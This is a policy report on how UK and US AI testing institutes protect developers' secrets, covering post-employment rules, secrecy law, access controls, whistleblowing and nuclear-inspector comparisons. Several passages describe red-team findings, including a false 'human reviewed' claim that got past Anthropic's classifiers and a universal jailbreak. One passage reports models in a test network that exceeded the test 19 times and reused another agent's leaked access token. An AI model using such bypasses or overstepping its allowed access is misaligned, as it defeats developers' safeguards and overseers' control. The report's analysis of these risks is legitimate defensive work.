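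Irving writes in his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, that he left Google DeepMind to join the UK institute in December 2023 and started work the following April. He was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit that will research alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The post is undated, but it mentions the institute's tests of Mythos, so it must be from 2026.

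Moving to a research nonprofit carries less risk than joining a rival developer. But Irving is also staying on as an adviser, so he may keep learning about developers' models while running an outside organisation. Rules for departing staff don't fit this arrangement, so the institute would have to decide what an adviser in this position may see, and reconsider if the nonprofit took money from a developer.

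*Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fall resigned after about three months, but does not name a next employer. Beaumont's return to GCHQ is the least worrying move on the list, because an intelligence agency vets its staff more strictly than the institute does.

None of the known destinations is a start-up or another country's government. This is weak evidence about where other staff go, because news reports and announcements cover directors and chief scientists, not the engineers who find most of the jailbreaks. The UK institute's contracts are often short, so many people have presumably left without publicity. An engineer who took a job in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen might never appear among the known destinations.

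A British rule against working for foreign companies would also block most of the obvious next jobs for institute staff, including many that do Britain no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American owner.

### How the British rules work

The business appointment rules date from 1975. They apply to all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts, and cover jobs in Britain and abroad. According to the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, one of their aims is to stop a company gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone who has seen "commercially valuable or sensitive information about any competitors".

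Most officials have to apply for approval only if the new job meets one of seven tests. Three of them matter most to a tester:

- the tester had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years in government;
- they had privileged information affecting the new employer in those two years;
- they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors at any time in their official work.

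Someone who had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet all three on joining either company, and would then need approval before accepting or announcing the job. A tester who moved to a university to study bird migration would probably meet none and could leave without approval.

How long the rules last, and who decides, depends on seniority.

| Grade on leaving | Rules last | Who decides | Published? |
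|---|---|---|---|
| Below the senior civil service | One year, exceptionally two | The department | No requirement |
| Deputy director or director | Two years | The department | Yes, in summary |
| Director general or permanent secretary | Two years | The prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | Usually |

The department can approve a job outright or attach conditions that last up to two years from the official's last paid day. It can impose a waiting period, restrict lobbying, or keep the person out of particular parts of the new employer's business. It must tell the new employer about any conditions.

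The Cabinet Office warns, in guidance published under the same title as the rules, that sometimes neither conditions nor a delay can deal with an official's knowledge of commercially sensitive information, and that the department will then advise that the job is not appropriate. So the department can already object to a red-team researcher joining a rival of the company whose safeguards they had been attacking.

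The Cabinet Office has presumably made these decisions for the institute's staff since the science department was broken up in July 2026. It is also responsible for the rules, so it could easily write special guidance for testers.

Secondees and contractors are a harder case. The UK government said in its *Letter to Lord Pickles* (2022) that departments now tell incoming secondees on arrival how the rules apply to them. But the current rules don't list incoming secondees among those who must apply. A secondee from a developer would return to an existing employer, which doesn't seem much like taking a new appointment. Contractors are not civil servants, so an institute would need to put any limit on their next job in their contract.

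### What replaced the advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, took over the advice on senior officials. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the advice on former ministers, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the change.

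ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that restructuring alone would not be enough. Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* reports that the committee handled more than 370 cases in 2024–25, its largest caseload ever. The change makes little difference to most testers, because ACOBA never dealt with their grades and the Commission doesn't advise on them either.

The Commission did take on auditing how departments handle junior cases. In April, Markson (2026) reported in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* that the first audits would cover 20 ministerial departments and look for inconsistencies in their decisions from 2025–26. A wider review of the rules for senior officials was due to finish in the autumn. In November, the Institute for Government was still calling for reform in its comment *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*.

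### What happens on a breach

People who break the rules face very few consequences. The Commission publishes breaches on its website and in its annual report, and the press may cover them. Ministers who commit a serious breach may now face a demand to repay their severance pay, but a researcher whose fixed-term contract has ended usually has none to repay.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission, a watchdog on standards in public life, examined enforcement of the Business Appointment Rules in July 2026. Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, reports that critics told the Commission the rules were "toothless". Legal experts had concluded that the government could enforce them only by creating criminal penalties. The Commission recommended exploring sanctions, including against companies that hire people in breach, and a central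 public register of serious offenders and their employers.

Sanctions on employers are the more promising idea for AI testing. A former tester can ignore a letter from their old department, but a developer that wants government contracts or continued testing by the institute has something to lose. The institute would also have few employers to watch.

### What the science department actually decided

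The science department published ten decisions on departing officials between January 2025 and March 2026. None of the job titles mentions the testing institute. The table shows what happened to the four officials who had worked on AI. Its last column leaves out the standard conditions, such as the ban on using privileged information.

| Former post | Last day | New employer | Start | Further limits after leaving |
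|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | 28 February 2025 | Anthropic | 18 March 2025 | No contact with the UK government for three months, no lobbying for its benefit for a year |
| Director, AI opportunities and policy | 1 June 2025 | Nscale, which supplies computing power for AI | To be confirmed | No lobbying for a year |
| Head of AI engineering | 1 December 2025 | Anthropic | 2 December 2025 | None |
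| Head of AI incubation | 31 March 2026 | Tony Blair Institute | 13 April 2026 | No lobbying for a year |

The first three decisions are in DSIT's *business appointment rules advice 2025*, and the fourth is in DSIT's *business appointment rules advice 2026* (2026).

The head of AI engineering became a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic the day after leaving government. The department could have imposed a waiting period but did not. That may well have been reasonable, since nothing public connects this official with the testing institute, and someone who builds software for ministries may know nothing about OpenAI's safeguards. The same goes for the deputy director, whose job was international policy. The two cases show how the department treats a move to Anthropic, but not how it would treat a tester who made the same move.

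The conditions on the deputy director were mostly about influence. They allowed work on a cooperation agreement that the government had signed with Anthropic in February 2025, the month the deputy director left. The agreement includes joint research with the testing institute, so a former official could end up working with the institute on the company's behalf, with the department's approval. It isn't public whether the deputy director had helped negotiate the agreement.

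All ten decisions barred the official from using privileged information, nine restricted lobbying, and none delayed the new job. The head of AI engineering was the only one with no restriction on lobbying, while a director of communications who moved to the national cricket board was banned from lobbying for a year. Each decision makes sense on its own, since communications directors are more likely than engineers to lobby ministers. But lobbying restrictions, the department's usual tool, have almost no effect on engineers, who are the people an AI developer would hire for what they know.

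In one more specific decision, the department told a deputy director leaving for Universities UK, the universities' lobby group, to take particular care with information about the spending review and research funding. It could do the same for a tester by naming the companies and kinds of finding the tester should not discuss. That would be more useful than the standard wording, though the department would have to leave the details out of the published version. The same decision still contains the words "[Insert Company Name]", so someone evidently approved it without completing the template.

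The lists probably leave out most testers, because departments don't have to publish decisions about staff below the senior civil service, and few of the institute's researchers are likely to hold a grade that high. If a researcher who had studied a developer's safeguards left for another job, the developer might learn about the move from LinkedIn rather than from a published list.

### Stricter terms for a prime minister

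Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the UK institute opened, got much tighter terms when he became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics for two years after he left office. He could not advise on bids for government work or initiate contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it had set up internal procedures to keep to the terms.

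Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, and ACOBA thought the gap had made his information less current. But it found it hard to show that everything he had known was out of date. A tester who moves straight to a rival developer has no such gap, and may know its competitors' safeguards in more detail than a prime minister would.

ACOBA defined privileged information as non-public official information that someone gets through their post. A tester's notes on a developer's weak points would almost certainly qualify. But the Cabinet Office also lets former officials draw on their "skills and experience". If a former tester suggests trying a certain kind of attack first, it may be impossible to tell whether the idea comes from ten years in the field or from last month's test of a competitor's model.

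### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The main public argument of 2026 was about holding two posts at once. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. He had helped set up the taskforce that became the UK institute, and had stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025.

On 31 July officials learned that Clifford meant to join Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). They decided he could keep his ARIA post if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, and agreed terms with him in August. On 2 September he announced the new job, in which he would deal with governments outside North America. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a clear conflict of interest. Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September.

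The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has alleged Clifford did anything improper. But ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so the chair of a public body was about to work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said he had no part in, or sight of, ARIA's commercial talks with the company.

Clifford agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Fortnightly reports are a good idea because they help the department check that a promise to step aside is being kept.

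Onwurah asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald described the safeguards in some detail but didn't answer the question. For a testing institute, the answer should be yes. Nobody who has accepted a job at one of the developers should have access to unreleased models, even if they promise to stay away from that company's models.

### What US law forbids

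The main American law on officials' next jobs is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It is a criminal law, so in one way it is much stronger than the British rules. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026), a notice about its own former staff, sets out the main bans:

- Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a personal and substantial part.
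- For two years, they may not do so on matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old agency to seek official action for someone else.

All three are bans on talking to the government. They don't bar a former official from any job, and the law sets no waiting period. The Federal Trade Commission states that the bans do not cover behind-the-scenes help or a former employee's knowledge of nonpublic information.

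Suppose a tester at the US centre spends a year evaluating OpenAI's models and then joins Google. If each evaluation counts as a specific matter, the tester is permanently barred from arguing about those evaluations before the government on Google's behalf. But the tester could legally start at Google the next day and advise its engineers on safeguards, because section 207 doesn't prohibit this. Secrecy duties would still apply to what the tester said there.

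The Federal Trade Commission thinks other rules fill part of the gap, because lawyers' professional rules generally forbid them to help behind the scenes on matters they handled in government. But engineers have no equivalent professional body that could bar them from practising.

### Work for foreign governments

Section 207 separately limits work for foreign governments and foreign political parties. For one year after leaving, former senior officials may not represent them before the US government, or advise them, with the intent to influence its decisions. A former director of the US centre could not help a foreign ministry lobby the US government for access to American models. The limit wouldn't stop that director from helping the same ministry build its own testing laboratory, and it doesn't apply to junior testers.

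Congress has placed tighter limits on people who leave certain intelligence posts. These limits could cover testers at the NSA but would not normally cover staff at NIST. Export controls can also bar Americans from sharing certain technical knowledge with foreigners.

Under the British rules, an application to work for a foreign government goes through the ordinary process, and the department can refuse it. But if a tester ignored a refusal and moved to a country unfriendly to Britain, publishing the breach on a watchdog's website would do little to deter them. The institute's best protection is to notice the risk before the person leaves.

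### Knowledge of rivals' models

Both systems developed in response to older worries. An official might do a company favours in the hope of a job, or a former official might use old friendships to win contracts or change policy. Testing institutes face these dangers too, and limits on lobbying help reduce them.

The more serious danger is that an AI company could hire a researcher who has tested a rival's safeguards and save months of work, without asking the government for anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said that researchers at the US centre had tested both its earlier and its new safeguards and found them extremely strong, as Mitchell reported. Those researchers now know what changed between the two versions and what effect it had.

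One part of the British guidance could even make departments less concerned about moves that should concern them more. Departments are to treat a return to a former profession as a reason for less concern, because the person had the expertise before they joined. That is sensible for an accountant, but an engineer might leave OpenAI, spend 18 months at the institute studying Anthropic's safeguards and then go back to OpenAI. Most of their skills would predate the government job, but they would have gained their knowledge of Anthropic at the institute, and OpenAI is one of the companies that could use it best.

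### Would longer waiting periods help?

A waiting period works because this kind of knowledge goes out of date. Developers repair weaknesses and replace their models, often within months. Suppose, with an invented rate, that the value of what a tester knows halves every three months. After *t* months the share that remains is:

(1/2)^(t/3)

If confidential information loses half its value every three months, a six-month wait removes three-quarters of the value. About 6% is left after a year and less than half a percent after two years, so most of the benefit comes in the first few months. The real rate surely differs from one item to another. A particular jailbreak may be worthless once the developer has fixed it, while the general design of a company's safeguards could stay useful for years.

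But long waits would hurt recruitment. The Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from joining the public sector. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped requiring former staff to get clearance before taking part in certain matters, partly because the requirement had made it harder to hire specialists such as economists and technologists. The agency had an interest in finding its own rule too burdensome, and its notice gives no figures for how many people the rule deterred. Still, its reasoning is plausible, because technologists could join other agencies that had no such rule.

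The institutes compete in an even tighter market. If a researcher had to wait six months without pay after a one-year contract, the wait would be half as long as the job. If a developer had offered $300,000 a year, the wait would cost the researcher $150,000 in salary. Many good candidates would take the developer's job instead of joining the institute.

Paying people while they wait removes much of this problem. British rules already allow it, though the department must first look for other work for the person and consult the Cabinet Office. At the top advertised salary of £145,000, six months' pay is £72,500. If 20 testers a year left for developers and each had to wait six months at that salary, the total would be £1.45 million, or about 2% of the UK institute's £66 million budget. The institute could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on people who aren't working.

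A cheaper way is to count the waiting period from when the tester last saw sensitive material, instead of from their last day. The science department told both the deputy director joining Anthropic and the director joining Nscale to withdraw from live policy discussions immediately. The institute could likewise move testers to public models as soon as they started talking to a developer. If they then worked for three more months, half the invented value would be gone by the time they left, and the institute would have had useful work from them throughout.

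For anyone who knows of unrepaired weaknesses in the systems of a new employer's rivals, a gap of three to six months between last seeing those rivals' secrets and starting the job seems about right. A tester who has worked only on public models needs no wait, and neither do most people who leave for a university. In the hardest cases, the department could also bar the person from working on safeguards at the new company for a year and ask the company to confirm the condition in writing, as Anthropic did for Sunak.

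The US centre has fewer legal tools because section 207 contains no waiting period. NIST could write its own rule, as the Federal Trade Commission once did, but it would then be asking more of its staff than most other agencies do. It would do better to begin with the early move to public models, which needs no new law and places no burden on departing staff.

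## What limits what a staff member can see, copy and disclose?

A waiting period only delays a tester's move to a new job, while secrecy law forbids the tester to pass on certain information and technical controls can stop them from copying it. Technical controls also guard against careless staff and people vetting missed, but they can't make someone forget what they have already learned.

### British secrecy law

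The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former civil servants and government contractors to make a "damaging" disclosure of certain official information without authority. The House of Commons Library's *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy* lists six categories of this information: security and intelligence, defence, international relations, information that might lead to crime, foreign confidences, and the powers used to intercept communications. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

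Developers' trade secrets are not on that list. A tester who told a rival company when Anthropic planned to release a model would probably commit no offence under the Act. Publishing a working jailbreak might be an offence, because the crime category includes information whose disclosure is likely to result in an offence.

Secrets from foreign governments may have better protection. The Act covers confidential information from another state, and a court may infer damage from the fact that it was confidential. The same safeguard design could therefore be an official secret if American officials passed it on in confidence, but not if the developer sent it directly to London.

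*Official Secrets Act 1989, Section 12* (1989) defines Crown servants, who include civil servants, and government contractors. Contractors include people who provide services to a minister's department or work for a firm that does. A consultant who tests models for the UK institute is clearly a government contractor, and a secondee on another employer's payroll probably is too. An academic guest who pursues their own research might not be.

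Ministers can put some people under a stricter rule by notifying them that their work supports the intelligence services. Anyone notified commits an offence by disclosing any security or intelligence information from that work, even if the disclosure does no damage. The notice lasts five years and ministers can renew it. It would suit testers who work closely with GCHQ, but it isn't public whether any have received one.

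The Library counted fewer than one prosecution a year, and the attorney general must approve each case. Dismissal is a more realistic threat, because the Civil Service Code forbids staff to disclose any official information without authority, even after they leave. According to an Oxford University Press chapter on media law, a civil servant who leaks sensitive information to the press will almost certainly lose their job even without a prosecution. The chapter cites the case of Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office official accused of leaking documents to The Observer and the New Statesman. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2008, shortly before the trial, after accepting that the government's own papers undermined the claim that the leaks were damaging.

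A tester who has left government can no longer be dismissed for disclosing a developer's information. English law also doesn't treat information as property that can be stolen. In Oxford v Moss, in the late 1970s, judges held that a student who took an exam paper had not stolen the information in it. The developer could still sue the tester for breach of confidence. Prison becomes a serious possibility if the tester acts for a foreign state, because the National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of 14 years for disclosing trade secrets in such cases.

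### American secrecy law

The US Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) fits AI testing much better. It forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. An employee who breaks it loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

GovInfo's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* applies to someone "being an officer or employee", so it may not cover a former tester who first discloses a secret at their next job. For company staff on a formal exchange programme, it covers anyone who "is or was" assigned to an agency, so their duty continues after the assignment ends. Recruits to the US Tech Force draw a federal salary, so they probably count as ordinary employees. Guest researchers and most contractors do not appear to be covered.

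Prosecutors must show that the defendant was an officer or employee and disclosed confidential information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. Such prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, recorded two in the 2026 financial year as of August, in a federal workforce of roughly two million (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*).

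The law against stealing trade secrets, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, fills some of the gap because it applies to anyone. But it covers only thefts intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a leaker with a grievance may not intend that.

| Rule | What it protects | Maximum penalty | After the job ends? | Secondees, guests and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
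| Official Secrets Act 1989 (UK) | Six kinds of state information | Two years in prison | Yes | Contractors, probably secondees, some guests |
| Civil Service Code (UK) | All official information | Dismissal | Yes, but with no job to lose | Only if their terms include it |
| Breach of confidence (UK) | Trade secrets and other confidences | Damages and a court order | Yes | Yes |
| Trade Secrets Act (US) | Business information learned at work | One year in prison and dismissal | Unclear for employees | Company staff on formal exchanges |
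| Theft of trade secrets (US) | Trade secrets taken for someone's economic benefit | Ten years in prison | Yes | Yes |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Whatever it lists | Usually damages and a court order | If the agreement provides for it | Anyone who signs |

### Nondisclosure terms

Contracts could close most of these gaps, but most of the relevant terms are unpublished. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the UK institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models during a three-year partnership. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it has a rule on personal data but none on trade secrets. It allows separate binding agreements, and Google would be unwise to share safeguard designs without one.

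According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part. NIST did not publish the agreements' nondisclosure terms. The government also has not published the nondisclosure requirements that Executive Order 14409 mentions alongside its insider-risk condition.

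A developer needs more than a promise from the centre because so many agencies are involved. A better agreement would bind each tester by name, wherever they work, and require the government to report a suspected leak to the developer within about a day. The developer could then start changing its safeguards before anyone had proved who was responsible.

### What passes through the developer's interface

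Testing through the developer's interface protects the weights well because they don't have to leave the company. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take up two terabytes.

The interface protects much less of the information surrounding the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave both institutes direct access to scores from its classifiers, the programs that spot and block dangerous exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A tester who can see the scores can tell whether each change to an attack brings it closer to working.

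OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for suspicious use, because the testers' work required such use. By the end of the exercise, the UK institute judged that anyone developing a universal jailbreak would set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably ban them. A dishonest tester would not face that risk, and their private experiments would look much like their assigned work.

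Logs are therefore better at showing how much someone copied than why they copied it. They can also be incomplete. OpenAI offers some outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", which keeps test questions secret but leaves the company without its own record of them. It isn't public whether government testers get the same terms. If they do, the institute needs to keep a log that its testers can't edit.

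Ding's case shows how an employee can get around such records. According to prosecutors, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

The UK institute monitors its own network. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a simulated network to attack, with real internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test in 19 incidents. In one, OpenAI's model reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

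The same monitoring might catch a person uploading a large archive. But three days could be too long, and a tester who photographs a screen transfers no data over the network.

### Who needs to know?

Neither institute appears to have said publicly whether it has a separate team for each developer or a list of who may read which safeguard designs. Both may have these controls without disclosing them. The UK institute's job advertisements suggest that it organises much of its testing by subject, such as cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons, so one tester may see the same kind of weakness at several companies.

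Giving each tester access to only one developer's models would reduce the damage from a single leak. If 12 testers can all see four developers' models, any one of them could expose all four companies. If they are split into four teams of three, with one team per developer, each tester could expose only one company, and the number of people who could expose each developer would fall from 12 to three.

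Restricting each company's results to a separate team makes it hard to compare safeguards across companies, and a team of three is short-staffed when one person is ill. One or two senior staff could see all four sets of results. They would need only the conclusions for most comparisons, so the working jailbreaks could stay with each team.

NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems includes regular log reviews and least privilege, which means that each account can access only what its user's work requires. Britain's NPSA also advises employers to match access to the role. Neither testing institute has published how it applies this advice to developers' secrets.

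*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends need-to-know limits and access that expires, and it lists access that persists too long as a separate risk. The paper, written for the defence think tank RUSI, concerns private evaluators rather than governments, and Google supported the project. It also describes how, after Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving the recipients didn't let Meta control what happened to the copies afterwards.

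Secure rooms and separate computers are easier to document at other agencies. Anthropic reports that staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a nuclear question is dangerous, prepared at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. Classified testing can therefore produce findings that ordinary engineers can use, if someone rewrites them for that purpose.

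Britain's testing institute has joined a research programme on protecting model weights and other sensitive data, according to the government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*. The research is on future protections, so it doesn't show which protections the institute's own computers have now.

### Checks while people are in post

Repeated checks, such as the yearly form for DV holders and the continuous vetting of cleared Americans, mostly depend on whether someone holds a clearance rather than on which secrets they can see. Since 2012 US federal agencies have also had to monitor how people use classified networks, but this wouldn't cover notes about a jailbreak on an ordinary NIST laptop.

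None of these checks, as published, covers which developers' secrets a person has learned since the last one. An institute could add this with little extra work. Once a year, and whenever a tester changes project, a manager could review which models and documents the tester can open and remove access to any they no longer need. The tester would update their declaration of shares, outside work and job offers at the same meeting.

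### Knowledge that leaves without a file

RAND, an American research institute, has studied how to protect what it calls algorithmic insights, the ideas behind AI systems as opposed to their weights. These ideas exist partly in people's heads, and RAND warns that they can leak through conversations or a screen that someone else can see.

Download logs and bag searches can't detect information that a staff member has memorised. For example, government testers found that adding a false statement that a human had reviewed the material could get it entirely past the classifiers in an early version of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic has since fixed this, but until then anyone could have remembered the trick after reading it once. Staff can remember which attacks fail just as easily.

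RAND says practical steps can substantially reduce the risk. One step institutes and developers can take together is to fix vulnerabilities quickly, so that what testers remember goes out of date. OpenAI and the UK institute met roughly weekly during their 2025 work, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. After government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. This kind of redesign protects against former testers as well as outside attackers, though former testers may still know more than most people about how the company thinks.

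Sharing nothing would prevent leaks, but it would also prevent most fixes to safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that without pre-release testing, the UK institute misses the period when the developer can still change the safeguards before launch.

### Reporting a danger that others are hiding

The rules that stop a tester from selling a secret could also silence someone who believes that officials or a developer are hiding a danger. The problem is more urgent in the US now that the centre no longer publishes its findings.

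In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including most civil servants, who report crimes or dangers to health and safety. The protection is strongest for reports to an employer or an approved outside body, and much harder to get for reports to the press. It doesn't apply if the disclosure is itself a crime. The Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence, so a tester could go to prison for revealing a real danger.

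A British tester can lawfully raise a concern with a manager or with the department's nominated officers, who hear concerns in confidence. If the response is unsatisfactory, the tester can complain to the Civil Service Commission about a breach of the Civil Service Code. It is less clear where to take a disagreement over how dangerous a model is, which may not involve a breach.

The heads of the institute have a more direct route. De Zoete and Burnikell's warning to the prime minister was dated 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published it the next day. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham quoted their conclusions to a parliamentary committee. An alarming message can evidently move quickly through an official channel, but this one was useful to Burnham,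 who was already seeking an international agreement on AI. A junior tester whose finding embarrassed the government would have to persuade several people to pass it on.

American law gives federal employees more freedom to disclose information. It protects those who reveal a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even to a newspaper, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its release. The Trade Secrets Act may be such a statute, so publishing a developer's confidential data would be legally risky. It is safer for a tester to go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside the department, to the independent Office of Special Counsel, or to Congress. The tester must follow special procedures for anything classified.

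Nondisclosure agreements for government employees must state that they don't override whistleblower rights. A separate law gives contractors' employees similar protection, but a guest researcher with no contract or grant may have very little.

There is a strong case for controlling disclosure, though it applies much more to attack methods than to the fact that a model failed a test. Nobody can withdraw a jailbreak once it is public, and a tester may not know that the developer is already fixing the weakness. Developers could also stop sharing unreleased models if testers decided for themselves what to publish.

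Control also works badly when a complaint goes back to the officials who chose to stay silent. Each institute should name someone outside its chain of command who may read developers' confidential material, has technical advisers and can demand an answer within 30 days. If the answer is inadequate, that person should be able to tell a committee of Parliament or Congress that a serious finding is in dispute, without describing how to reproduce it. The US inspector general and the UK Civil Service Commission already have much of the necessary independence, but the Commission would need a wider remit and people who understand the tests.

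## How do nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and drug regulators handle the same risk?

Nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and drug reviewers have handled other people's secrets for decades, so their record of what goes wrong is much longer than that of AI testing institutes. None of their employers relies mainly on background checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets a country reject an inspector, American bank supervisors limit where examiners may work next, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits the shares its staff may own. Each of these rules has also had public problems at least once.

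### How a country accepts a nuclear inspector

The IAEA checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Its inspectors visit reactors and uranium plants, audit their records, take samples and compare the buildings with the designs the government has declared. They learn industrial secrets, and sometimes the layout of a site that another country might want to attack.

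Each country signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. Under the IAEA's model text, an inspector needs the consent of the country concerned:

1. The agency's director general sends the government the inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade.
2. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse.
3. If it accepts, the director general may designate the inspector for that country.
4. The government can still object at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else.
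5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board, on which 35 countries sit.

The model text doesn't require the government to give a reason. It also lets the government send an escort with the inspectors, as long as the escort doesn't delay them. A country can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and have the agency read them there.

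Some countries add their own conditions. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* excludes inspectors who are nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism, and requires government escorts at all times. The Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) lets officials turn inspectors away if the agency hasn't sent their personal data in time.

The agency's own hiring checks seem lighter. The IAEA's *Job Description* (2025) for an inspector says serious candidates "may be subject to reference and background checks" and doesn't mention a security clearance. An international body has no police or intelligence files of its own, so it relies partly on governments to object to people they distrust.

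The IAEA's staff regulations, in a text from 1975, forbid inspectors and other staff to pass unpublished information to any person or government without permission, or to use it for private advantage. The same rule applies after they leave, but it doesn't restrict where they may work.

### When a government objects to the best inspectors

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors at once. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts on enrichment, the process that can turn uranium into bomb material. He condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement "formally permitted" it.

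A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and that there were already no American or British ones. The IAEA's board could have acted on the refusals, but according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, it took no action at its November meeting.

Pressure on an inspector can also be informal. Chris Charlier, a Belgian who led the agency's 15-person team in Iran, told a German newspaper in 2006 that the agency's head had taken him off the job at Iran's request. The New York Sun's *U.N. Nuclear Chief Pulled Inspector at Iran's Request* reports his side of the story.

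Iran had a better pretext for objecting to inspectors in 2025. After inspecting the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May, two inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's office on the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. In June, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow. In August, Iran objected to both inspectors.

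According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, so the agency considered the objection unjustified. Nothing public suggests that the pages helped the attackers. But the agency was judging its own staff's mistake, and a government whose plant had just been bombed was unlikely to accept its word. A testing institute that mislaid a developer's safeguard design would have the same difficulty, and would do better to have an outsider assess the damage.

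Since the attacks, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Even a treaty obligation can fail to secure access, and the AI institutes in Britain and the United States have no treaty that entitles them to it.

### An inspector who warned his own government

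Roger Richter, an American, was an IAEA inspector when Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq in June 1981. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, he resigned within days and told a Senate committee that the IAEA could not have detected Iraq diverting plutonium to a bomb. JTA also reported that the State Department admitted an American inspector had warned the US mission to the IAEA in a report the previous year that Iraq planned to build a weapon. A senator on the committee also received internal IAEA documents, though JTA's account doesn't establish who supplied them.

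The warning appears to have broken the rule against giving unpublished information to a government, though Richter may have thought the danger justified it. He also complained, in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. This shows how narrow the choice of inspectors can become, though it doesn't prove that Iraq had rejected everyone else.

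In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, replied that Richter had never been to Iraq and that making plutonium there would have required large, visible changes to the reactor. Confidentiality prevented Gruemm from publishing details of the Iraqi reactor, so the article used drawings of a similar one in France. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, but most of the work on it came after the bombing, so the discovery doesn't settle who was right about the reactor.

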